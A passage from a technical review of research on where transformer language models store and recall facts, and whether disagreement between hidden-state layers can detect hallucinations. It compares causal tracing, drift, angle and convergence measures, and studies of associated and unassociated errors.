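In September 2025, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* extended this work to 17 models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters. They came from the GPT, LLaMA and Qwen families, and included versions of Qwen and LLaMA that DeepSeek had trained further. For each model, the researchers used 100 facts that it completed correctly and concentrated on the last token of the subject.

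For most GPT and LLaMA models, causal tracing showed the familiar pattern of largest effects in early MLPs. In Qwen models, early attention layers also had large effects. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, attention's effect was highly concentrated in the fourth of its 28 layers.

The researchers then picked the layers where the effects were most concentrated and severed either attention or the MLP there. To do this, they restored the hidden state and then put back the corrupted output of the severed component. The table shows how much the average indirect effect fell as a result.

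| Model | Severing attention | Severing the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

On this test, even the Qwen models depend mostly on MLPs. The researchers suspected that the method understates attention's role, because information blocked in one attention layer can reach the token through another. So they ran a stronger test, setting attention's output at the last subject token to zero across five consecutive layers and moving this five-layer block up the network one layer at a time. They did the same for the MLPs.

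After each intervention, they took the model's 50 highest-ranked tokens and counted how many were similar to words that appear with the subject on Wikipedia. They treated two words as similar if their vectors in a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For example, "combat" and "fight" count as similar, at 0.71, but "movie" and "cinema" do not, at 0.68.

Blocking early MLPs caused a substantial drop in most GPT models and in LLaMA-3.1-8B, while blocking early attention caused one in LLaMA-3.2-3B and most Qwen models. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen depended on both, and its 7-billion version gave inconsistent results. The paper plots the drops as curves without stating their sizes, so the blocking results are harder to compare across models than the severing results.

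The researchers trust the blocking test more and conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers. Their argument about alternative routes explains why severing attention had little effect, but not why severing the MLPs had a large one. Together, the results of the two tests fit better with the view that Qwen models need both components.

Early attention could also matter because it combines the pieces of a name, so that the state at "le" can reflect "Space" and "Need" as well. This would be a simpler explanation than storage. Blocking this step may prevent the network from identifying the subject at all. The researchers tested a version of this explanation by repeating causal tracing with 100 single-token subjects, and Qwen's early attention still had large effects. That counts against the explanation, although they did not repeat the blocking. In all four models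 they tried, single-token subjects also increased the effects at the word just after the subject, so the position of recall depends partly on how the tokenizer splits a name.

None of the design features the study compared (MLP size, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary size) distinguishes the model families that rely on early attention from those that rely on early MLPs.

The location premise depends more on the depth of these layers than on which component recalls the fact. The decisive layers were early in every model family. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, attention's effect peaked in the fourth layer, while the one-third rule would score layers 9 to 18. LLaMA-3.1-8B is less clear. Its MLPs matter in the early layers, but the paper doesn't specify where "early" ends, and its main severing test covers layers 0 to 15. CoCoA scores layers 10 to 21 of the instruction-tuned version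 of this model, so the two ranges may overlap. Ravfogel and colleagues found the answer most readable at around 75 per cent of this model's depth on T-REx, or near layer 24. The best range for this architecture is therefore mostly below CoCoA's if a researcher wants the layers that build the representation, and above it if they want the layers where the answer is easiest to read.

### Storing a fact and selecting it

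*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why it is hard to identify where a network recalls facts. It shows how to set an MLP's weights without ordinary training so that the MLP stores a given list of facts. Replacing the MLP in a one-layer transformer with one that stored different facts made the model give the new answers, and raised its prediction loss on unrelated tokens by only about 3 per cent. The construction needs vectors that distinguish one subject from another and outputs that the rest of the network can decode, but neither requirement restricts it to a particular depth. If trained models favour some layers, the cause must lie in how deep networks learn, not in what a single MLP can store.

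Ravfogel and colleagues showed that an MLP can also be essential to recall without storing any facts. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 made-up subjects, with up to 16 relations each. After training, each subject's input vector already contained all its attributes added together, and the MLP picked out the one that matched the relation in the prompt. To confirm this, the researchers froze the MLP, drew new random facts and calculated new subject vectors to encode them. The MLP gave correct answers for a substantial share of the new facts with no further training.

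Severing that MLP would ruin the model's recall even though the facts are stored elsewhere, so tests that sever or block a component show only that the answer depends on it. The distinction matters less for layer disagreement than for editing, since a disagreement score could respond to the selection of a fact as well as to its retrieval from storage. Still, "where the model recalls facts" can refer to at least two places.

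When Ravfogel and colleagues made the small models' vectors too short to hold all the facts, 78 to 84 per cent of the errors were correct facts about the right subject that answered a different question, as if a model gave someone's birthplace when asked for their occupation. The subject's attributes were present, but the model selected the wrong one. In a deep model, the equivalent step might be when attention extracts an attribute at the end of the prompt, but nobody has shown that pretrained models fail in this way.

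The tracing and blocking experiments on pretrained models all used facts that the model got right, so they show only where successful recall happens. The hypothesis also requires failed recall to affect the middle layers, which these experiments didn't test. A failure in the selection step could instead appear in later layers, at a different token.

### Tokens in the question and tokens in the answer

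The location evidence also concerns a different part of the text from the one that CoCoA scores. Causal tracing, the blocking tests and the newer probes found the important states at the subject's last token, which is normally in the question. ConMLDS and fMLDS use tokens that the model has generated. Suppose that someone asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model replies with one token, "Canberra":

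| Position | What the network does there | Does CoCoA score it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Australia" in the question | Builds up attributes of the country, from the early layers on | No |
| The last token before the answer | Extracts the capital, largely in the upper layers | Unclear |
| "Canberra" in the answer | Processes the chosen word and predicts what follows it | Yes, if the definition is read literally |

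Read literally, the formulas use the hidden state at each answer token's own position. But the model predicts each token from the state one position earlier. Subbalakshmi and colleagues do not discuss this offset, and a program that saves hidden states during generation could easily label that earlier state with the token it was used to predict.

The decoder's design favours the literal reading. When several next tokens are plausible, CoCoA extends each into a candidate span and compares the spans. All the candidates follow the same text, so they share the hidden state that predicts their first token. If the program used that state, the one-token candidates "Canberra" and "Sydney" would receive the same disagreement score, and the score could not help choose between them. For longer candidates, the hidden states used would differ only from the second token onward.

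If the literal reading is right, the score begins after the network has selected the answer. The early layers at "Canberra" would presumably build up attributes of Canberra, much as GPT-2 XL's did for "Iron Man", and they would do the same for "Sydney", which is at least as famous. A difference between the true and the false answer would have to come from attention comparing the city with the question and detecting a mismatch. That is possible, but it would be closer to checking an answer than to recalling one, and none of the tracing experiments tested for it.

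The other reading would bring the score closer to recall, since it would include the position where attention extracts the answer. But the chosen layers would end too early. In GPT-2 XL, the heads whose weights link subjects to answers lie mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the middle third ends at layer 32, so for many correct answers some of the extraction would happen after the last layer that ConMLDS covers. fMLDS would count that late extraction as disagreement even when the answer was right.

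The distinction is less clear for longer answers. If the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", its output contains the subject, and the state at "is" predicts the city. If the span covers the whole sentence, the score averages all the positions in the table with the words around them. The phrasing of the reply and the point where the decoder ends the span therefore determine whether the score covers the site of recall.

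Disagreement at the answer could still be linked to failed recall at the question. Attention carries information from the subject to the end of the prompt, so a weak or confused representation of Australia could disturb everything computed after it. But the experiments on location are not direct evidence for such a link. Taken at face value, they would justify measuring the hidden states at the subject's last token, starting well below the middle third, before the model has written anything. Subbalakshmi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Ji and colleagues predicted the risk of hallucination from the query alone.

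## Whether a correct answer changes less from layer to layer

Subbalakshmi and colleagues designed CoCoA to penalise spans whose hidden states change a lot between the middle layers, on the premise that correct answers change less. Other researchers have built detectors that do the opposite, flagging answers whose hidden states change too little. Detectors of both kinds have beaten chance on the same set of maths problems with open-weight models of about 8 billion parameters.

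### Hallucinated answers that change less

Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, argue that a network producing a sound answer keeps refining its key concepts from one layer to the next, and that this refinement is weaker in a hallucinated answer. They call the amount of refinement drift. To measure it, they find the tokens that the last token of the answer attends to most at each layer, keep a fixed share of them, and average their hidden states into one vector, k(l). Drift is the average Euclidean distance between these vectors at neighbouring layers:

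drift = (1/(L − 1)) × [|k(2) − k(1)| + … + |k(L) − k(L − 1)|]

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers had lower drift, or change from layer to layer, than its right ones. Drift separated the two with an AUROC of 0.76. The full D2HScore also measures how widely the tokens' vectors spread out within a layer.

Ding and colleagues also tested drift alone on four models, and the combined scores in that test match those they report for Belebele, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The AUROC for drift ranged from 0.60 for Qwen1.5-7B to 0.95 for a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further for long reasoning. For the Llama model, drift did only slightly better than the average probability of the model's top token, which gave 0.92 on the same questions.

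GSM8K and Belebele give little evidence about factual recall, because GSM8K mostly requires arithmetic and Belebele supplies a passage that contains the answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that draw more on stored knowledge, D2HScore reached 0.70 with Llama-3.1-8B, but Ding and colleagues report only the combined score for that test.

The formula also picks up changes in which tokens are averaged, as well as changes in the hidden states. The program selects the key tokens again at each layer, so k(10) and k(11) may average different tokens. The distance between them could then be large even if layer 11 added nothing to any token. Averaging all the tokens would avoid this, but when Ding and colleagues tried it, on one model and dataset, it did worse than keeping the top 40 or 50 per cent. It isn't clear how much of that difference came from switching between tokens.

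### Longer steps and smaller turns

A study from the year before helps explain how drift and CoCoA could both be right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, computed a Euclidean measure and an angular one on the same answers. They averaged the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer, which gives a chain of vectors from H(0), before the first layer, to H(L), after the last. They then measured the length of each step along the chain and the angle through which the vector turned:

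magnitude = average of |H(l+1) − H(l)|, divided by |H(L) − H(0)|

angle = average angle between H(l) and H(l+1), divided by the angle between H(0) and H(L)

The divisions stop an answer from scoring high just because its starting and finishing vectors are far apart. A high magnitude therefore means that the hidden states took a long path relative to the distance between those two vectors. With Qwen2-7B, correct answers had a higher magnitude and a lower angle than wrong ones on all four datasets that the researchers plotted, so their hidden states took a longer path but turned less.

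The table gives the AUROC for each measure alone on two models, where a high magnitude or a low angle counts as a sign of a correct answer.

| Type of task | Llama-3-8B, magnitude | Llama-3-8B, angle | Qwen2-7B, magnitude | Qwen2-7B, angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.745 | 0.717 | 0.757 | 0.681 |
| Reasoning | 0.556 | 0.627 | 0.620 | 0.645 |
| Knowledge | 0.618 | 0.639 | 0.611 | 0.619 |
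| Reading | 0.569 | 0.643 | 0.710 | 0.695 |

All sixteen values are above 0.5, so both rules work to some extent. A wrong answer can change less than a right one by Euclidean distance but more by angle. For example, suppose one layer moves a correct answer's vector from (4, 0) to (4, 2) and a wrong answer's from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The correct answer's vector moves farther (2 against 1) but turns less (27 degrees against 45). Its cosine distance is 0.11, against 0.29 for the wrong answer.

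Wang and colleagues give much the same explanation, saying that the intermediate states of wrong answers lie closer to the origin, where a step of a given length turns the vector further. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot made by principal component analysis, which usually shifts the data so that its average is zero. The plot's origin therefore may not be the true origin of the hidden states. Comparing the lengths of the original vectors would be a more direct test.

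The two rules don't hold for every model. With Llama-2-7B, magnitude alone scored 0.47 on the reading task, slightly worse than guessing. With Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, magnitude alone scored 0.75, but magnitude minus angle scored only 0.38. Including the angle must have worsened the ranking, which would mean that the angle was larger for this model's correct answers.

For most of these models, the angular results support CoCoA, but only indirectly. CoCoA's measure, ConMLDS, is the average cosine distance between neighbouring middle layers, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged angles over all the layers and divided by the total turn. A larger angle always gives a larger cosine distance, but the two measures can differ once several steps are added up. Four turns of 10 degrees add up to the same angle as a single turn of 40, but their cosine distances add up to only 0.06, compared with 0.23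 for the single turn.

The knowledge row is the most relevant to factual recall. Its values run from 0.61 to 0.64, a weak signal for both magnitude and angle. A combined score reached 0.75 with Llama-3-8B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, but Wang and colleagues don't separate magnitude from angle in that result.

### Late change as the arrival of a fact

Chuang, Xie and colleagues had already proposed in *DoLa* (2023) that change between layers could be a sign of a correct answer. They reasoned that lower layers supply words that fit the sentence and upper layers add factual knowledge. In their example, the model must name the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, but Seattle is a tempting wrong answer. Seattle's probability stays high throughout the network, while Olympia's rises in the upper layers, so subtracting the early prediction from the late one should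 favour Olympia.

DoLa does this for every token the model writes:

1. It applies the logit lens to a set of earlier layers. For the 32-layer LLaMA-7B, the set is every second layer in either the lower or the upper half of the stack, and the researchers choose the half for each task beforehand.
2. It computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each of these predictions and the final one, and picks the layer where the divergence is largest.
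3. It discards every word whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top word's.
4. It scores each remaining word v as log p_final(v) − log p_early(v), where p_early is the prediction at the chosen layer, and turns the scores back into probabilities with a softmax.

Suppose the chosen early layer gives Seattle 50 per cent and Olympia 10, while the final layer gives them 45 and 40. Seattle's probability changes by a factor of 0.9 and Olympia's by a factor of 4. If no other word passes the third step, DoLa gives Seattle 18 per cent and Olympia 82. Without the third step, an absurd word that rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 per cent would get the highest probability, because it grew by a factor of 100.

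Chuang and colleagues use the same reasoning to choose the layer that differs most from the last. If the prediction changes a great deal after some layer, they infer that later layers probably added knowledge it lacked. They first saw the pattern when LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, while those for words such as "was" and "the", and for phrases copied from the question, had settled by the middle layers.

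A larger count supports this. Chuang and colleagues fed LLaMA-7B about 3,250 existing sentences in which annotators had marked the names, and recorded which earlier layer differed most from the last at each token. For names, it was a layer from 20 to 30 in 59 per cent of cases. For other tokens, it was in that range in only 22 per cent of cases, and in most of the rest it was the input vector, before the first layer had added anything.

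That count compares names with other words, not true answers with false ones. A false answer to a question about a capital is usually a name too, so "Sydney" could change as late as "Canberra" does.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, looked at this more closely in LLaMA-2-7B. They saw the same split in a sentence about the Chinese Revolution of 1911. Predictions for names and dates kept changing in the higher layers, while those for easy, functional words settled by the middle layers. They then tracked individual candidates at the step where the model wrote "Sun", the start of "Sun Yat-sen". In the upper layers, the probabilities of several surnames rose sharply from low values, while those of the other candidates rose gently.

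The surnames included Li, Ma, Lin and Chen as well as Sun. Wu and colleagues treat all of these as factual tokens, but at most one can begin the right name. In this example, a late rise showed that the network was choosing among names, but not that it had chosen the correct one.

Their decoder nonetheless favours words that rise late. For each candidate, it takes the word's probability at each of several layers and divides it by the sum over those layers, so that the shares add up to 1. It then computes the entropy of the shares:

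entropy(v) = −[the sum, over the chosen layers, of share(l) × log share(l)]

new score(v) = p_final(v) × e^(−λ × entropy(v))

The constant λ sets the strength of the adjustment. (The published entropy formula lacks a minus sign. As printed, it would make the decoder favour words whose probabilities stay steady, but the description makes clear that the opposite is intended.) Suppose one word has a probability of 35 per cent at all four chosen layers, and another has probabilities of 1, 1, 8 and 30 per cent. Their entropies are 1.39 and 0.72. With λ at 1, their scores become 0.088 and 0.146, so the word that rose late scores higher than the steady one.

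*In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) seems to show the reverse. Correct answers were often readable inside the network well before the output. The researchers applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the last token of the question's subject, after layer 26 of LLaMA-2-chat-7B's 32 layers, and checked whether the model's answer was among the 50 highest-ranked words. Of the 365 answers they judged by hand, 81 per cent of the correct ones and 24 per cent of the incorrect ones were in the top 50.

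They also give the example of the prompt "Fabrizio Spada passed away in". The correct answer, "Rome", was strongly active at some of the prompt's tokens by layer 26, whereas "Manila", a false alternative supplied by the dataset, appeared only just before the output. Although the false answer appeared later, the model itself answered "Rome", so the example doesn't show how a hallucination develops.

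Another difference is that Chen and colleagues looked at tokens in the prompt, while DoLa, the method from Chuang and colleagues, uses the position that predicts the next word. According to Geva and colleagues' account of recall, attributes first build up at the subject, and attention later carries the right one to the end of the prompt. "Rome" could then be present at the subject by layer 26 and still arrive late at the position where the model predicts it. The two findings are compatible, but neither study measured whether the middle layers are steady.

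### Early settling as a sign of confidence

In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues report the findings closest to the expectation behind CoCoA. They track the cosine similarity between each layer's hidden state and the final one, the same comparison that underlies fMLDS, the CoCoA score that uses the last layer as its reference. In the examples they examined, this similarity was steady early on and then converged quickly for confident answers, while for uncertain answers it fluctuated for longer in the early layers and converged slowly.

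Starting from layer 10, their detector finds the layer where the similarity curve bends most sharply. It then computes a stability score, which is 1 minus the variance of the similarity up to the bend, and a convergence score, which is the average rise in similarity per layer after it. The detector adds the two scores with equal weights at each token, then combines the token scores using attention. On GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached an AUROC of 0.71. Ding and colleagues got 0.76 on the same benchmark by treating a lack of change as the warning sign.

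The formulas fit this description less well than they first appear to. The final state's similarity to itself is always 1, so the rises after the bend must add up to 1 minus the similarity at the bend:

convergence = (1 − s) / (number of layers after the bend)

Here s is the similarity at the bend. If the bend is at layer 20 of 32, the convergence score is 0.05 when s is 0.4 and 0.025 when s is 0.7. The answer that is already nearer its final state therefore counts as less confident. In fMLDS, distance from the final state counts as a sign of hallucination, so half of this detector conflicts with CoCoA's rule.

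The stability score, the half that agrees with CoCoA, does poorly on its own. Bu and colleagues tested it on six models and four question-answering datasets. Its AUROC exceeded 0.6 in only three of the 24 tests and was below 0.5 in ten. The three results above 0.6 all came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.71. This is some support for early steadiness on factual questions, but another model scored 0.46 on the same dataset.

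The combined detector did much better than either part. With Qwen-7B on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages, stability scored 0.51 and convergence 0.47, but their sum scored 0.77. Two weak scores can combine this well if the errors in one cancel those in the other. Bu and colleagues call the scores complementary but don't show that their errors cancel. Until someone does, the combined result can't count as evidence that stability works on its own.

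### How far the results conflict

The studies differ in almost every choice a researcher has to make.

| Study | Measure | Layers | Tokens | What goes with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subbalakshmi and colleagues | Cosine distance between neighbours or to the last layer | Middle third | All in the span | Less change (the hypothesis) |
| Ding and colleagues | Euclidean distance between neighbours | All | Those with most attention | More change |
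| Wang and colleagues | Euclidean distance and angle between neighbours | All | All in the answer | Longer steps, smaller turns |
| Bu and colleagues | Cosine similarity to the last layer | All, split at a bend | All, weighted by attention | Early steadiness, then fast convergence |
| Chuang and colleagues | Jensen–Shannon divergence from the last layer | Lower or upper part | The next token | Not compared; names change late |
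| Wu and colleagues | Each candidate's probability across layers | Middle to upper | Each candidate for the next token | Not compared; names rise late |

The comparison by Wang and colleagues shows that the choice of distance measure can reverse the direction of the result. The opposite results from Drift and CoCoA therefore don't necessarily contradict each other, but the premise that a correct answer changes less from layer to layer can't be tested until a measure is specified.

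The choice of which layers to include could have the same effect, even with a single measure. Suppose a correct answer's vector moves by 1 unit at each of 12 middle layers and by 6 at each of 10 later ones, while a wrong answer's moves by 2 and then by 3. The wrong answer changes twice as much in the middle layers, which fits the stability premise. Over all 22 layers, however, the correct answer changes more, by an average of 3.3 units per layer against 2.5. DoLa reports a pattern of late change in names, so a correct name might be steady in the middle layers and still change a great deal near the top.

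The choice of tokens could also reverse the result, because only some of these scores cover the position where the network selects the answer. A detector that keeps only heavily attended tokens may even leave out the name.

The type of task seems a less likely cause, at least for the two newer models that Wang and colleagues tested. Both measures changed in the same direction on knowledge questions as on mathematics, though the signal was usually weaker. Still, a wrong answer on GSM8K may come from a multiplication error even when the model recalled every relevant fact correctly. The drift result on GSM8K is a reason to doubt that hallucinations in general are unstable, but it is much weaker evidence about recall, which is all that the stability premise concerns.

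A decisive comparison would use one model and short factual questions with no supplied passage. Researchers would collect true and false answers of the same kind, such as one city against another, matched for length and for the probability the model gave them. They would then compute ConMLDS, fMLDS and the plain Euclidean distance on the same hidden states, over the middle third of the layers and over the whole stack, at both the answer and the token before it, and record the lengths of the vectors. If false answers had higher cosine distances in the middle layers even when the vectors were equally long, that would directly support the stability premise. If the difference disappeared once the vector lengths matched, CoCoA's score would reflect shorter vectors rather than instability.

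## Hallucinations that use the ordinary recall process

Even if failed recall does make the middle layers disagree more, a disagreement score could catch only the hallucinations that come from failed recall. The method assumes that most hallucinations do. This assumption fits well when a model gives a birthplace for an invented person, since the model has nothing to recall. It fits less well when a model names Sydney as Australia's capital. Text about Australia often mentions Sydney, so the model may retrieve the name the same way it would retrieve a fact.

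Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated these two kinds of error in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They would call "Sydney" an associated hallucination, a false answer that draws on what the model has learned about the subject. They would call the birthplace an unassociated hallucination, which hardly depends on the subject.

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

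The researchers turned facts from Wikidata, an open database, into 12,293 unfinished sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed each one. When an answer was false, the researchers ran the model again and blocked later positions from attending to the subject's tokens, here "Barack Obama". They computed the JS divergence between the output probabilities with and without the block. They labelled the hallucination associated if the divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

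The table works through both kinds with invented figures and a vocabulary of two cities. Orla Vendrick is an invented person.

| Prompt | Normal run | Subject blocked | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | Sydney 90%, Paris 10% | Sydney 10%, Paris 90% | 0.37 |
| Orla Vendrick was born in the city of | London 60%, Paris 40% | London 50%, Paris 50% | 0.005 |

The network gives a famous capital instead of "Sydney" when "Australia" is removed, so "Sydney" must have depended on the country's name. Its answer stays much the same when "Orla Vendrick" is removed. At a threshold of 0.2, the Sydney error would be classed as associated and the Vendrick error as unassociated.

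LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so associated hallucinations made up 16 per cent of its errors. For Mistral, the figure was 14 per cent. These low shares seem to support the coverage premise, but they depend heavily on the questions. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, 5 per cent of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1 per cent were associated hallucinations and 94 per cent were unassociated ones. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 per cent, so associated hallucinations made up 29 per cent of the errors. Well-known subjects probably make up a larger share of people's questions than of a sample from Wikidata.

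The threshold also keeps the share of associated hallucinations low. It is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it, and a hallucination that depends on its subject as much as those answers do counts as unassociated.

To test whether associated hallucinations use the same process as correct recall, the researchers corrupted the subject's hidden states, blocked attention from the subject to the last token of the prompt over five layers at a time, and corrupted the last token's hidden states. They measured how far each intervention shifted the output probabilities. Correct answers and associated hallucinations depended on much the same layers and positions, while the effects on unassociated hallucinations were much weaker. The attention result was almost guaranteed because the labels came from a similar test, so the other two interventions are better evidence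 that the processes are similar.

### Detection scores for each kind

Cheang and colleagues then tested five signals that other researchers had used to detect hallucinations. For the three internal signals, they trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations of one kind. They tested every signal on 200 of each and averaged the AUROC over five random splits.

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
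|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Last token's final hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every signal detected unassociated hallucinations fairly well and associated ones badly. Page views, which contain no information from the model, did almost as well as the hidden states on unassociated hallucinations. A probe that seems to detect falsehood may therefore be detecting obscure subjects.

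A single overall score can hide poor detection of associated hallucinations. If one probe achieved both of LLaMA's last-token scores, it would rank an associated hallucination above a correct answer only 69 per cent of the time. Its AUROC on the model's natural mix of errors would still be 0.89, because 84 per cent of those errors were easy to detect.

The researchers conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether the answer is true. The states still seem to carry some information about truth, since 0.69 is well above guessing. The researchers tested only short factual completions, so the result may not extend to summaries or long answers.

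### What each kind should do to layer disagreement

If "Sydney" and "Canberra" reach the output through the same process, as Cheang and colleagues' account implies, the layers should change by similar amounts for both. ConMLDS, fMLDS and the Euclidean measures should then distinguish associated hallucinations from correct answers little better than chance. Cheang and colleagues did not measure disagreement between layers.

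Unassociated hallucinations should differ from correct answers, but possibly in the wrong direction for CoCoA, which treats a lack of change in the hidden state as a good sign. Less information travels from the subject to the last token, so the researchers infer that the layers make smaller updates there. The hidden state would then change less than it does for a correct answer, which would fit the finding by Ding and colleagues that wrong answers drift less.

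The evidence for smaller updates is indirect, because it compares different prompts at the same layer instead of the same prompt across layers. In LLaMA's early layers, the last-token states of any two prompts of the same kind had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated ones. The angle between a typical pair of correct answers grew from 26 to 78 degrees, so each state must have turned by at least 26 degrees on average. For unassociated hallucinations, the minimum is 17 degrees. But unassociated hallucinations could have turned just as much, because two states that turn together stay close to each other.

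Two other findings suggest more disagreement for unassociated hallucinations. Their output probabilities were spread over more candidates, which might make the logit lens predictions switch from city to city between layers. The subject's hidden states were also about 5 per cent shorter than for correct answers in layers 10 to 15, and adding the same vector to a shorter one changes its direction more. The expected result for unassociated hallucinations therefore depends on the measure and the token, while for associated hallucinations it is the same under every measure.

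### Familiar names and missing facts

A model can also recognise a subject without having stored the fact needed to answer the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition in the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as the sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A feature is active when it is part of the sum.

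The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they looked for features that were active at the last token of known names but not of unknown ones, and the reverse. Some features distinguished known from unknown names across all four types. One was active on "Michael Joordan" and another on the correct spelling. In Gemma 2 2B, the separation improved up to around layer 9 of 26, just inside the middle third, and then levelled off.

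These features also affect what the model does. When the researchers added the unknown-name feature to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the known-name feature made it invent an answer about a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, so these experiments show what the features can do more clearly than how much they do in normal use.

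The known-name and unknown-name features also changed how attention heads extract an attribute from the subject. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced that weight even for a known name, and adding the known-name feature increased it. A name that only looks familiar could therefore trigger the same flow of information as a correct answer.

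Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model. The model declines by default because a set of features that promote "I can't answer" is active for any question. A familiar name activates other features, called known-answer features, that suppress this default. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, it said that Batkin plays chess.

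The suppression can also happen when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. In one sense, this error fits the coverage premise, because the model failed to recall a paper by Karpathy. But the model probably recalled its answer from what it had learned about Karpathy's field, which would make the error an associated hallucination.

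Training a model to refuse prompts can make associated hallucinations a larger share of the errors that remain. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its answers to 1,000 others that it had completed correctly. On new prompts, it refused 82 per cent of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28 per cent of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5 per cent of the prompts that it had answered correctly. If these rates held for the whole dataset, associated hallucinations would rise from 16 per cent of all errors to 43 per cent of those that remained. Training on associated hallucinations instead worked poorly, as the model refused only 33 per cent of new examples of the same kind.

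### Confident errors about facts the model can recall

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though it has stored the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examines such errors in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, using two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly over repeated attempts, then changed the prompt in a seemingly trivial way and collected the new errors. Because synonyms and other near-misses can look like errors, they applied strict filters that removed 10 to 45 per cent of the cases.

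In some of the remaining hallucinations, the model's certainty was above the researchers' threshold for high certainty. The researchers call these errors CHOKE, for Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence. To check that the errors were not random, they compared the questions that caused them under two prompts. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by probability, 27 per cent of the questions that caused a confident error under either prompt did so under both. The overlap between same-sized random sets of hallucinations was under 4 per cent.

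Methods that withhold an answer when the model is uncertain missed a large proportion of these errors. Whether the errors count as failed recall depends partly on the definition. The model did not produce a fact that it had stored, but its output probabilities showed little uncertainty. The study did not test whether its middle layers disagreed. A probe-based method worked better on these errors than existing methods did, so the hidden states contained some useful information about them.

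### Whether hidden states contain more than the output

Researchers disagree about how much of this information is missing from the output. In an early study, *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) found that the hidden states of LLaMA models differed between genuine and fabricated answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) went further and argued that a model may encode the right answer while repeatedly giving a wrong one.

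Probes were trained on four Mistral and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a probe at the last token of the exact answer reached an AUROC of 0.85 with Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap was smaller, at 0.83 compared with 0.79.

The researchers also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some types of question, those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. The model's usual answer to these questions is wrong almost by definition, so any method that sometimes picks another answer will look better, though the probe still had to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones.

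Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to predict which type of error a model was prone to on a question. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model kept repeating the same false answer. The test did not measure whether an answer was true, but the split resembles the one between unassociated and associated hallucinations.

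A comparison with one output score at a time leaves open whether several together would match the probe. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the answer's text and length, token probabilities, agreement between repeated samples and the prompt into one baseline. They then measured what hidden states added:

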